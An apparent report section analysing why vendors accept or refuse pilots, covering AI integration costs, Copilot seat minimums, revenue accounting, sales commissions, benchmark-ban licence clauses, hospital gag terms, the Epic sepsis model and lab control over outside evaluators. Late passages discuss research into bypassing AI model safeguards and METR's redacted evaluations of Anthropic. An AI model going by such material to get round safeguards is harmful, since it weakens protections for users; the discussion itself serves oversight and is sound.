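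Lock-in gives a vendor a reason to agree to a pilot only if the pilot makes a sale more likely, because a customer who buys without one becomes locked in too. With the probabilities from the last section and an average loss of $105,000 per pilot, the unknown firm would agree to a pilot if a full sale were worth about $311,000 or more, and the incumbent only if it were worth about $1.2 million or more. Lock-in can raise the value of a sale past either figure. If the pilot makes a sale less likely, lock-in gives the vendor even more reason to refuse.

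Lock-in also depends on how much the customer sets up during the pilot. Fifty people working with sample data can stop using the product the next day. After a pilot with live interfaces, real records and retrained staff, stopping is expensive, and the customer may buy a mediocre product to avoid starting again. Vendors should therefore be most eager for deep pilots when the customer pays for the setup or the vendor can reuse interfaces it built for other customers. They should be most reluctant when they have to pay for new interfaces and the customer would probably buy anyway. A vendor can also shift the risk to the customer by requiring a minimum purchase.

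### AI products are cheap to try and expensive to connect

A company can try an AI model through a programming interface in an afternoon. A developer sends it test questions and pays a small amount for the text it processes. The company has no data to migrate and hardly anyone to train, so the vendor has almost no reason to refuse a trial.

Integration costs return when the company wants an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions in other software. An agent that handles billing complaints has to read customers' accounts, issue refunds and record them in the books. It also has to respect the permissions of whoever is using it, or an employee could use it to find out a colleague's salary. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites a finding that most corporate connections to generative AI don't use the company's normal single login, which suggests many firms have yet to do this work.

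Costa argues that choosing a capable model and proving that it can work is usually the fastest stage of a company's AI project. Most of the effort and risk of failure come later, when the company connects the model to its data, sets up controls, redesigns the work around it and persuades people to use it. He draws on published surveys and his own experience of deploying AI at a technology services firm, but his breakdown of the effort is an illustration rather than a measurement. If he is right, a company learns little about the cost of the finished system from a successful proof of concept.

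Skipping a step during a pilot may only postpone the work. *AI Is Ready. Enterprises Are Not. Vendors Need to Fix It* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, reports that projects often stall after a successful pilot because legal, compliance or security staff raise issues that the product was not designed to address. It also criticizes many vendors for expecting customers to clean up their data before work starts. A vendor can use this condition to delay a pilot for a long time without refusing it.

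AI may eventually do much of the integration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, using a real project inside a large enterprise. One engineer had spent four months there building a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The agents first had to work out 17 requirements by questioning a simulated customer who began with a vague request. The best models discovered more than 80 percent of the requirements withheld from them.

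Building the system proved harder, and only two of eight runs met the targets for accuracy, valid queries and speed. One agent's system answered 76 percent of the questions in a standard benchmark correctly, above the target of 60 percent, but 13 of its 100 queries for the customer's real questions were invalid, against a limit of 10. A proof of concept on standard data would not have revealed those invalid queries. Liu and colleagues, who work at Oracle, studied only one project, and they ran no Claude model in the building stage, although Claude models had done best at discovering requirements. Changing the coding tool turned one of the failures into a pass, so the cost of integration could fall quickly.

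### Vendors' engineers inside the customer's firm

For now, AI companies are paying *forward-deployed engineers*, whom a vendor places inside a customer's organisation, to do this work. The data-analysis company Palantir created the role, and until 2016 it had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers (Orosz, 2025, *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*).

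Between May and July 2026, four providers committed about $9 billion to forward-deployed engineers, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. OpenAI's new Deployment Company accounts for $4 billion, Microsoft for $2.5 billion, a venture between Anthropic and several investment firms for $1.5 billion, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) for $1 billion. Not all of this will pay for integration. The AWS figure includes marketing funds and credits, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026), and OpenAI plans to spend part of its money buying other firms.

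Quartz (2026) reports that AWS will send each client five or six engineers for cycles of about 45 days, so one cycle takes seven and a half to nine engineer-months. If an engineer costs $25,000 a month, a cycle costs roughly $190,000 to $225,000, whether 50 people or 5,000 use the result. AWS charges a fixed price for an agreed outcome, so it bears the cost of overruns, which the vendors in the transportation interviews tried to cover by padding their bids. It can presumably afford this because customers whose projects succeed will keep paying for its cloud services.

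These engineers are scarce. OpenAI (2026) expected its Deployment Company to begin with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, while more than a million businesses had adopted its products. In teams of six, they could serve 25 customers at a time. A vendor with so few engineers has good reason to turn down a small customer that wants a deep pilot, even one willing to pay, because the same team could work for a larger customer.

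AI companies are trying to increase the supply of people who can do integration work. *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes Anthropic's venture for mid-sized companies that lack the staff to do the work themselves. In October, Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. The first groups come from consultancies and large customers such as Accenture and Morgan Stanley, so people outside Anthropic will do much of the integration work.

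AI companies seem willing to start small. OpenAI says a typical project will begin with a few important workflows, and Anthropic's venture also begins with a small team. But a customer that has engineers rebuilding its workflows has already made a large commitment, so these projects are closer to the first phase of a deployment than to a pilot the customer can easily abandon.

Integration may also create lock-in. Forrester warns that the cost of moving rises as a customer's data, workflows and knowledge accumulate around a vendor's platform. Amazon promises that its engineers will train the customer's staff and leave them self-sufficient. These claims can both be true because the finished system runs in the customer's own AWS account. The customer may no longer need Amazon's engineers but would still have to rebuild much of the system to leave Amazon's cloud.

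## Licence minimums, cancellation rights and sales commissions

A vendor can make a small trial pointless without refusing one. If the smallest order is 300 licences for a year, a customer that wants to test the product on 20 people has to pay for the other 280. Minimums and long commitments determine whether a customer can afford a test, while other contract terms, such as benchmark bans, limit what it may publish about the test.

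### The 300-seat minimum for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. *Ten things you need to know before buying Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Foley, 2023) reports that about 50 companies tried it in the spring of 2023. From July, Microsoft ran a paid, invitation-only preview that had 800 customers at its peak.

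Microsoft staged the release of Copilot carefully, but the terms it set at general availability on 1 November 2023 ruled out most pilots. It required each customer to buy at least 300 seats, or licences for individual users. Each seat cost $30 a month with an annual commitment, so the smallest order came to $108,000 a year. Microsoft offered no free trial and sold Copilot only to companies that already had one of two enterprise subscriptions.

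The minimum's effect depended on the customer's size. For a company with 10,000 employees, 300 seats covered 3 percent of the staff, which is a normal size for a pilot. A company with 400 employees had to buy seats for three-quarters of them, so testing Copilot on 20 people would cost it $5,400 per person instead of $360. Smaller firms could hardly buy it at all, and on the first day a customer complained on Microsoft's own forum that the rule shut out small businesses and non-profits (Mwelser, 2023, *300 seat minimum and Inclusiveness?*).

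Outsiders mostly guessed at Microsoft's reasons. The Decoder's *Microsoft Business Copilot costs at least $108,000 per year*, citing the German outlet Heise, says Microsoft had indicated that the minimum might be temporary. SAMexpert's *Sly Change in M365 Copilot* (2023), a commentary on Microsoft licensing, mentions speculation that the company was short of computing capacity and calls this plausible. In Practical 365's *Office 365 E3 and E5 Tenants Can Now Use Copilot*, Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft's office software, offered the same explanation for the rule about enterprise subscriptions.

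A shortage of computing power would explain why Microsoft wanted fewer customers, but a seat minimum is an odd way to ration it, because a minimum can push customers to buy more seats than they want. A cap on seats per customer would have been more direct. The minimum makes more sense if Microsoft was also short of staff to help new customers, since buyers had to go through an account representative.

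On 15 January 2024, eleven weeks after the launch, Microsoft announced that it was dropping the minimum. It kept the price and presented the change as a way to bring AI to businesses of all sizes. The smallest order fell from $108,000 to $360, and the 20-person test would now cost $7,200. Office 365 for IT Pros (2024) pointed out that the annual commitment stayed, so a company that wanted only three months still had to pay for twelve.

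Redmond welcomed the chance to run a real pilot with a small, representative group. When a reader complained that there was still no free trial, he replied that Microsoft has to build and maintain an index of the customer's documents when Copilot is switched on, so a trial costs more than one that only unlocks some features. Free trials for small businesses began only in July 2026, and schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Business*, a reseller's guide, notes that the first wave excluded the enterprise plans.

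### What business AI plans require now

Other AI vendors now sell their team plans in very small quantities. Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* lists a minimum of two members at $25 each a month, or $20 with annual billing. OpenAI's *Sign up for ChatGPT Business* lists the same minimum and prices for standard seats. A company can test either product for a month for $50. Google sells the Standard and Plus editions of Gemini Enterprise from a single seat, but it sells its cheaper edition for frontline workers only to customers with at least 150 users on Standard or Plus.

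Plans for large organisations have higher minimums. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists a minimum of 20 seats for customers who buy online and 50 for those who buy through the sales team. Online customers also can't remove seats during the year, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*. OpenAI doesn't publish a price for ChatGPT Enterprise, but the minimum is reportedly 150 seats at around $60 per seat a month. That would make the minimum annual bill about $108,000, the same as Copilot's at its launch.

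These minimums matter most to a company that needs enterprise features for its test. A bank may need audit logs and control over how long the vendor keeps its data before it can let even five employees use a product. Anthropic lists both among the features that Enterprise adds to the Team plan, so such a bank's smallest realistic trial is 20 seats for a year.

### How a right to cancel changes the accounts

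A customer might accept a large minimum if it could cancel without penalty after a few months, but vendors have an accounting reason to dislike that arrangement. The American accounting standard ASC 606 requires companies to record revenue as they deliver what they promised, regardless of when the cash arrives. RSM's *Revenue Recognition in the Technology Industry* (2026) explains that the standard defines a contract as an agreement that creates enforceable rights and obligations. A customer that can leave without penalty after 90 days has no enforceable obligation after that date, so the vendor's accountants treat the contract as lasting 90 days, even if its written term is three years.

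The vendor can't avoid this by arguing that the customer will probably stay. According to Deloitte's *Technology Highlights*, the likelihood of cancellation doesn't affect the decision. If the customer could leave on any day and get back the unused part of its fee, the vendor would have to account for the deal as a series of one-day contracts. A substantial cancellation penalty would restore the longer term.

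Listed companies also report their *remaining performance obligations*, the total price of what they have contracted to deliver but not yet delivered. Investors read this figure as a sign of future revenue. Vendors must exclude amounts that a customer can cancel without penalty, because the customer in effect has only an option to buy that part of the service.

Suppose a company signs a three-year contract for a hosted service at $10,000 a month, or $360,000 in total. One version of the contract gives the company no right to cancel, while the other lets it cancel without penalty after 90 days, treated here as three months.

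| | No exit | Exit after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first three months | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Remaining obligations on the day of signing | $360,000 | $30,000 |
| Remaining obligations if the customer stays past the exit date | $330,000 | $330,000 |

The exit doesn't affect revenue here, but it reduces the figure the vendor reports at signing by $330,000. If the deal closes on the last day of a quarter, investors see less than a tenth of its value in that quarter's remaining obligations. PwC's *Revenue recognition* gives a similar example, in which the customer can leave at any time on 30 days' notice. With a standing right like that, the missing amount isn't added back after three months. If the customer here could always leave on 90 days' notice, the reported figure would stay at about $30,000 until the contract was nearly over.

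A cancellation right can delay revenue itself when the customer installs the software on its own machines, because accountants usually treat such a licence as delivered on the first day. Suppose the $360,000 pays for a three-year licence worth $240,000 and support worth $120,000. Without an exit, the vendor records $250,000 in the first three months, which is the whole licence plus three months of support. If the customer can leave after 90 days with a proportional refund, the vendor records only $30,000 for those three months, and another $230,000 in the next three if the customer stays. The total is the same, but the vendor records $220,000 of it a quarter later.

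An acceptance test can cause a similar delay. Under ASC 606, a vendor may record revenue before the customer accepts the product if it can show objectively that the product meets the agreed specifications. If the contract requires the software to process 1,000 timesheets a minute, the vendor can check that in its own laboratory, and the customer's acceptance is a formality. If the software has to work with the customer's payroll system to the customer's satisfaction, the vendor can't know the result in advance and has to wait for acceptance before recording the revenue. A four-week acceptance test on software delivered in mid-December would then push the revenue into the next year. Under the same standard, when a customer receives a product for evaluation and has not committed to pay, the vendor can't record the sale until the customer accepts the product or the trial period ends.

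All this gives vendors a motive to refuse pilots, but there is little direct evidence that they act on it. A cancellation right doesn't change how much cash a satisfied customer eventually pays. Deloitte also allows a vendor to describe cancellable amounts separately in the notes to its accounts, so careful investors can still find them. The motive should be strongest at a listed company near the end of a disappointing quarter, and weak at a private start-up that mainly needs customers.

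### What a delay costs the salesperson

Under the earlier decision rule, a three-month delay costs the vendor only about 3 percent of a sale's value. The salesperson negotiating the deal can lose far more, because many software companies pay a higher commission rate to those who sell a lot in one quarter.

Ian Larkin, then at Harvard Business School, measured the effects of such a commission scheme at a leading enterprise software vendor. Kwak, who used to work in the industry, reports in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, and the average discount was more than 30 percent.

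*Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, a companion paper by Larkin that apparently concerns the same vendor, gives a typical commission scale. A salesperson who sells $250,000 of software and nothing else in a quarter earns 2 percent, or $5,000. If she has already sold more than $6 million that quarter, she earns 24 percent on the same deal, or $60,000. The count restarts at zero each quarter. Larkin describes such schemes as normal for enterprise software vendors.

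*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) compared the discount on each of a vendor's deals with how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. It found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them well, and that the resulting mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. Managerial Econ's pre-publication summary of the work, *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), reported that this loss was about as large as the vendor's commission payments and that 75 percent of sales took place on the last day of a quarter.

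Larkin checked whether the vendor was deliberately charging customers different prices, and found that this did not explain the pattern. A reader of Kwak's article, who had 25 years in the industry, offered another explanation. In his experience, executives chasing quarterly targets cause most of the discounting, since a salesperson rarely has the authority to take 30 percent off. Larkin reports in a companion paper that salespeople at the vendor could give 20 percent without approval, so managers must have agreed to many of the larger discounts. Under either explanation, the people selling the software have a reason to care which quarter a deal falls in.

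Suppose a customer wants a three-month pilot before buying $250,000 of software from the salesperson who has already sold $6 million. If she expects no other sales next quarter, the delay cuts her commission by 92 percent, from $60,000 to $5,000. If she instead offers 20 percent off for signing now, she earns $48,000, and her employer gives up $50,000 of revenue to avoid a delay that would hardly affect it.

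A salesperson can also gain from the delay a pilot causes. If she has nothing else to close this quarter and a very large deal due in the next, she might suggest the pilot herself. Salespeople at the vendor Larkin studied did postpone small deals in this way. When waiting would raise the commission by $10,000, they were over 30 percent less likely to close the small deal in the quarter before a big one, unless they were close to winning an annual award for high sales.

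Larkin did not study pilots, so the link to them is an inference from how salespeople timed purchases. It implies that a vendor may respond differently to the same customer's request for a pilot in March than in April, and that a discount for signing before the quarter ends may be a way of avoiding a trial. Customers could test this by recording when vendors accept and refuse pilots. The data are also fairly old. The companion paper's deals date from around 1998 to 2002, when customers bought large licences outright. A salesperson who sells monthly subscriptions may have less at stake on any one day.

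### Access for everyone at almost no cost

Some AI companies have offered their products to whole organisations for almost nothing, rather than setting a high minimum price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise to federal executive agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google then offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency through 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents for 18 months.

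In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over their military use, and the GSA ended its agreement with the company early. A federal judge suspended the order in March, but Anthropic's one-dollar offer would have expired in August anyway. On the original terms, OpenAI's offer also ended in August, Google's price lasts until the end of December, and xAI's lasts until March 2027.

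When the price is $1, an agency saves nothing by starting with 50 people, so it may give everyone access without deciding what it wants to learn. If the product has a fault, all the agency's staff are exposed at once. When the offer ends, the agency has to negotiate a price for a product that thousands of people may rely on. This is the "bargains-then-ripoffs" pattern that Farrell and Klemperer described, though the initial discount is unusually large.

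The agencies were in a better position than most customers because several companies made similar offers at once. An agency could run two products side by side and threaten to keep only one. It could also use a free year as a very large trial. For example, an agency with 10,000 employees would pay $2.4 million a year to buy everyone a seat at $20 a month. If its records showed that only 3,000 people used the product regularly, it could buy seats for just those people for $720,000 a year.

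Microsoft has made a smaller offer of this kind to firms with fewer than 300 employees. *Microsoft targets SMBs with Copilot-focused, partner-led trial* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that since 1 August 2026 these firms have been able to get 25 Copilot seats free for 30 days through a Microsoft reseller. The distributor Pax8 (2026) warns that the trial converts by default to a paid annual subscription for all 25 seats, with seven days to cancel. At the list price of $21 per seat per month, a firm that forgets to act owes $6,300 for the year. That is still much less than $108,000, and a reseller can cut the number of seats before the renewal.

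### Contract terms that leave room for a trial

A customer can often get a trial by changing who pays for it. In one common arrangement, the customer pays for a pilot and the fee counts toward the purchase. The vendor keeps the fee if the customer decides not to buy, and a customer that does buy pays nothing extra. The paid pilot also gives the salesperson a small sale in the current quarter.

A pilot fee that the vendor credits toward a later purchase has to be higher than an ordinary one. The incumbent in the earlier example needed $24,800 to agree to a pilot. If it credited the fee, it would in effect return the money in the 40 percent of cases that lead to a sale, so it would need to charge about $41,000. The vendor may also have to postpone recording part of the fee as revenue, because under ASC 606 a valuable discount on a future purchase can count as something the customer has already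 paid for.

With an opt-out clause, the customer signs the full contract now and can leave by a certain date. The vendor gets its signature before the quarter ends, and it can pay the salesperson's commission at once and reclaim it if the customer leaves. But the vendor must still leave the part of the contract after the exit date out of its accounts. A large cancellation fee would solve that problem but take away most of the protection the customer wanted.

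Customers also need to check when the 90 days begin. If connecting the product to payroll takes ten weeks, a period that starts at signing leaves less than three weeks of real use. Customers should ask for the period to start when their employees first use the product for real work. They should also write down beforehand what result would make them leave, because they may stay by default if they haven't acted by the deadline.

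Pay-per-use pricing, which already lets developers test AI models cheaply, can make both arrangements unnecessary. Customers pay for the computing power they use, so the vendor doesn't need a minimum order to cover its costs. The vendor also records revenue as the customer uses the service, so there is no three-year sum that a cancellation right would remove from its accounts. If the vendor also pays commission on usage, a salesperson loses little when a customer starts small, and gains if the trial leads to heavier use.

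With seat licences, the vendor gets paid whether or not anyone uses the product. A company that bought 300 Copilot seats and used 50 still paid $9,000 a month. With usage pricing, the vendor would earn nothing from the other 250 people until they found the product useful enough to use, so it would have a reason to help them try it.

AI vendors have moved only partly in this direction. Anthropic's current Enterprise plan charges for all usage separately and lets administrators set spending limits, but customers must still buy at least 20 seats for a year. Copilot's licence covers everyday features, and customers pay for more advanced work as they use it, according to Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*. In April 2026 OpenAI began selling business customers usage-based seats for its coding agent, Codex, with no minimum number, but it closed them to new customers on 24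 June.

Large customers that expect to use a lot of AI can also bring this problem back themselves by promising to spend, say, $1 million over a year in return for a lower price. The vendor then has a committed sum to report, and the salesperson has a deal to close by the end of the quarter, so both again have a reason to want the contract signed before the trial.

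## Reputation and control over published results

A vendor can agree to a pilot and still try to control who hears about the result. A successful pilot usually gains the vendor one customer, but a failure that becomes public may make every later customer hesitate.

### Why one failure can outweigh a success

The incumbent from the earlier example earns $400,000 on each sale and wins 30 percent of its prospective customers without a pilot. If it has 100 prospects a year and news of a failed pilot lowers that rate to 28 percent, it loses two sales, or $800,000, which is twice what it earns from one successful pilot. If 6 percent of its pilots end in public failure, that risk adds an average of $48,000 to the $60,000 cost of each pilot.

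News of a successful pilot may add few sales for an established vendor, because its customers already expect the product to work. Suppose good products succeed in 90 percent of pilots and poor ones in 60 percent, and customers buy if they see at least a 40 percent chance that a product is good. Customers who start at 50 percent would buy without a pilot. News of one success raises their estimate to 60 percent and they still buy, but news of one failure lowers it to 20 percent and they stop. An unknown vendor whose customers start at 35 percent has no sales to lose from a failure, and a success raises their estimate to about 45 percent, which is enough for them to buy.

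Vendors also choose which customers appear in their case studies. After 20 pilots, even the poor product would have about 12 successes to show, so a careful buyer learns little from another success story. A leaked failure is more informative, but outsiders often can't tell whether the product was bad or the customer never finished connecting it to payroll, so a vendor with a good product can fear publicity too.

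A vendor takes much less risk when it runs the test itself. Suppose two databases are equally fast, but the measured gap between them varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 10 percent. A vendor that runs five tests and publishes only the best one will, on average, report a lead of about 12 percent without falsifying any result. This stops working if customers can publish their own tests, which many software licences have forbidden.

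### DeWitt's tests and the clause named after him

In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to see how well his new database system worked. He and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill wrote a set of standard tests, ran them on several databases and published the results, as Dyck (2002) recounts in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*.

Oracle did badly in the tests, and the software engineer Dan Luu reproduces the figures in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*. In one test, which matched the rows of two tables using an index, Oracle took about nine times as long as the commercial version of Ingres, a rival database. Without an index it took more than 160 times as long, although another commercial system did just as badly. DeWitt also published results showing that his own system was slower than Oracle on several of the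 indexed tests.

DeWitt told Dyck that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, phoned DeWitt's department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university kept him. Oracle then added a licence term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its consent, and DeWitt recalled that "everybody soon inserted this clause", apart from IBM. Such terms are now called benchmark bans or DeWitt clauses.

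The ban probably spread because a vendor without one was at a disadvantage. Its rivals could publish tests that made its product look slow, but their bans stopped it from publishing tests of theirs. Olsson and Xin, in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, blame the clause for the many research papers that replace the names of the systems they compare with labels like "DBMS-X".

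IBM's licence let customers publish benchmark results if they disclosed their full method, installed the latest updates and followed IBM's tuning advice. Luu suggests that this is a reason to think IBM's database was faster than Oracle's or Microsoft's, though he adds that actual numbers would be better evidence. His reasoning applies the unravelling argument to licences.

The ban spread beyond databases. Network Associates, which sold security software, printed a notice that forbade customers to publish benchmarks or reviews without its consent. *State Standing Up for Users* (Dyck, 2002) reports that in 1999 the company used the notice to demand that the magazine Network World retract a review of its Gauntlet firewall. New York's attorney general sued the company in 2002 and won in January 2003.

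The victory was narrow. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce DOCKET SHEET* (2003) reports that the court held the notice unenforceable because it was separate from the licence agreement. According to the technology blog Freedom to Tinker, the ruling explained why the ban's wording was deceptive but not why the ban was unenforceable. On either reading, a vendor could still try putting the ban in the licence itself. Oracle (2025) does this in a licence that bars US federal buyers from publishing benchmark results without its written consent.

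The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 protects reviews by individuals who have accepted a standard-form contract. In *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal*, the software security specialist David Wheeler cites it as a precedent for outlawing benchmark bans.

### The retreat since 2021

In November 2021 Databricks announced a record on a standard test of large databases and said it had been 2.7 times as fast as its rival Snowflake. Within a week Databricks also replaced its own benchmark ban with a reciprocal clause. A competitor that tests Databricks must now let Databricks test its product and publish the results, even if the competitor's licence forbids that. Snowflake answered a few days later with a different result for the same test. The database engineer Mark Callaghan noted in *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (2021) that anyone could repeat Snowflake's run for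 about $300.

A reciprocal clause reverses the pressure that spread the ban, because a vendor that wants to publish a favourable comparison must first give up its own protection. AWS already had such a clause by October 2021, so Databricks did not invent the idea.

In June 2022 the data software company Cube sorted 28 commercial databases and data services by their terms on benchmarking. Ten still had a ban, four had a reciprocal clause and 14 had neither. At least two of the ten have since changed their terms. PlanetScale, which runs databases for other companies, used to forbid benchmarking and now allows it on reciprocal terms, as Dicken explains in *Transparency in benchmarking*. Google introduced a ban for its cloud services in October 2020 and later dropped its general consent requirement. But it now forbids customers to let a third party run the tests, so a customer without the necessary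 skills can't hire an independent laboratory.

The June 2023 version of Oracle's cloud agreement says that customers may not "perform or disclose any benchmarking or availability testing of the Services", except as the service specifications permit. Oracle's ordinary licence restricts only the publication of results, but this clause also covers private tests. A customer running a pilot would break it by recording how often the service went down, unless the specifications allowed that. Oracle may never enforce the clause against a customer that times its own payroll run, but a cautious legal department could still stop the test.

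In AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, the equivalent clause begins "You may perform benchmarks". Anyone who publishes a result must include everything needed to repeat the test and let AWS test their products in return. A hospital or university gives up almost nothing by agreeing, because it has no competing product for AWS to test.

AWS is much less open about products that it has not fully released. Its terms treat the existence of a beta service, and whatever a customer observes while testing it, as AWS's confidential information. Snowflake lets customers publish tests of its finished services if they show it the results first, but it requires written approval for tests of previews. PlanetScale and Databricks also exclude beta features from their permission to publish tests. Vendors have a fair reason for these restrictions, since a preview has known faults that they are still fixing.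 But the restrictions also mean that the public hears least about a product during a limited preview, when a warning could still protect most of its future users.

### Gag terms in hospital software

A fault in a hospital's electronic records system can injure a patient. In 2009 Ross Koppel, a sociologist, and David Kreda, a software designer, described in the medical journal *JAMA* how vendors of these systems protected themselves by contract. "Hold harmless" terms made clinicians responsible for errors even when the software had contributed to them. Confidentiality terms could stop a hospital from telling others about a fault. If a hospital found that its system sometimes displayed the wrong drug dose, for example, it might have been unable to warn other hospitals using the same product.

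These terms were still common six years later. In 2015 Politico used public records requests to obtain 11 contracts between health systems and six of the largest vendors. All but one contained a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. A hospital's lawyers would have had to consider such a clause before a doctor could publish a screenshot, though its presence does not prove that a vendor ever silenced anyone.

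A health department rule that took effect in 2020 under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 barred vendors of certified record systems from restricting what customers said about subjects including usability, security and their own experience of the product. Vendors could not enforce older contract terms that conflicted with the rule. They had strong reason to stay certified, because hospitals that use uncertified systems risk lower Medicare payments.

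The rule still let a vendor forbid a hospital to disclose what it had learned solely by helping to develop or test a product before its release. This exception resembles the one that AWS and Snowflake make for previews, although a regulator chose this one.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of a model that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the country's largest vendor of hospital records software, had built the model and supplied its own accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, where 7 percent of patients developed sepsis.

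Researchers at Michigan measured how often Epic's model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. A coin toss would get this right half the time. Epic had reported between 76 and 83 percent, but the figure at Michigan was 63 percent. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis and still raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

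Much of the gap came from which scores counted as predictions. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the figure rose to 80 percent, within Epic's range. But by then a doctor may already have noticed the infection and ordered treatment, and an alert would add little. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That objection may have been fair for Michigan's settings, but changing the alert level can't improve the 63 percent, because that figure covers every possible level.

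In 2022 Epic replaced the model that the study describes. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. From the start of 2025, a federal rule required vendors of certified systems to tell customers how they had developed and tested such predictive tools. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement.

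Epic's original figures may have been accurate for the patients and definitions it used. Michigan's researchers could measure and report how the model performed on their own patients because they had the scores, the medical records and the freedom to publish. A hospital that piloted the model on only 100 patients would have seen about seven cases of sepsis, too few to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

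### What frontier labs let outsiders publish

Outside groups routinely publish benchmark scores for new AI models, and frontier labs quote favourable ones in their own announcements. The Google Cloud clause also covers the Gemini models that Google sells through its cloud, so customers may publish tests of them on the same reciprocal terms.

Safety research has run into a different restriction. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out that the leading AI companies' terms forbade users from bypassing a model's safeguards. Testing whether safeguards work requires trying to bypass them, so researchers risked losing access to the model. A lab can give individual researchers permission, but then the lab decides who tests its model. Longpre and colleagues proposed that labs promise not to punish good-faith research.

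Outside evaluators can't answer some questions without a lab's cooperation. For example, to find out how much a lab's models are speeding up its own research, an evaluator needs to see unreleased models and internal records. The lab has to grant that access, and it can set terms for what the evaluator publishes.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team of six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It explained that some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

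Three weeks later METR published two reports on Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

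METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, and could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing, whereas under a benchmark ban they usually can't tell whether a test went badly or nobody ran one.

The missing evidence still matters because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion, but they have only METR's.

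METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A company with a veto might well have blocked the second conclusion.

Redactions have mattered less in other cases. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that no additional redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

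In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An assessor can refuse the delay, but one that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. A delay can harm the public more in AI than in most industries, because labs replace their models quickly. If a report on a new model appears three months late, many customers will already have adopted the model, and some will have moved on to its successor.

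### When vendors have a good reason to hold results back

Vendors most often justify controlling publication by arguing that outsiders run bad tests. Dicken, who works for PlanetScale, writes that people often run benchmarks poorly, sometimes on purpose, and that server location or machine type can change a result substantially. Callaghan agrees that benchmarking is hard but thinks vendors use this argument for bans in bad faith, because they have published many misleading tests themselves.

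A vendor can correct a bad test in public, as Snowflake tried to do in 2021, if the tester has disclosed the full method. The AWS and Google clauses require this disclosure. The argument for a ban is also weaker when the tester used the product as most customers do. If a database is fast only after an expert has tuned it for a week, a slow result is accurate for every customer without such an expert.

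Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to ban ordinary benchmarks. A customer who publishes that a query took 40 seconds doesn't reveal how the database works. Secrecy is a much better reason to restrict what an evaluator inside a frontier lab can publish, because the evaluator may learn about training methods that competitors would want to copy. Publishing those methods could also speed up AI development elsewhere, which would be a bad outcome for a safety assessment. But the lab decides what to redact, and a redaction that protects a secret can also spare the lab embarrassment. A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full report and state publicly whether the redactions hid anything unfavourable.

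Security can justify delaying publication. If an evaluator finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards, publishing it before the lab has fixed the problem would help attackers. Security researchers have long reported flaws privately and published them after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the vendor has fixed them. The deadline prevents the vendor from blocking publication indefinitely. This approach works well for hosted models, but with open weights an evaluator needs to find the problem before release.

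## Medical devices: phased introduction and its limits

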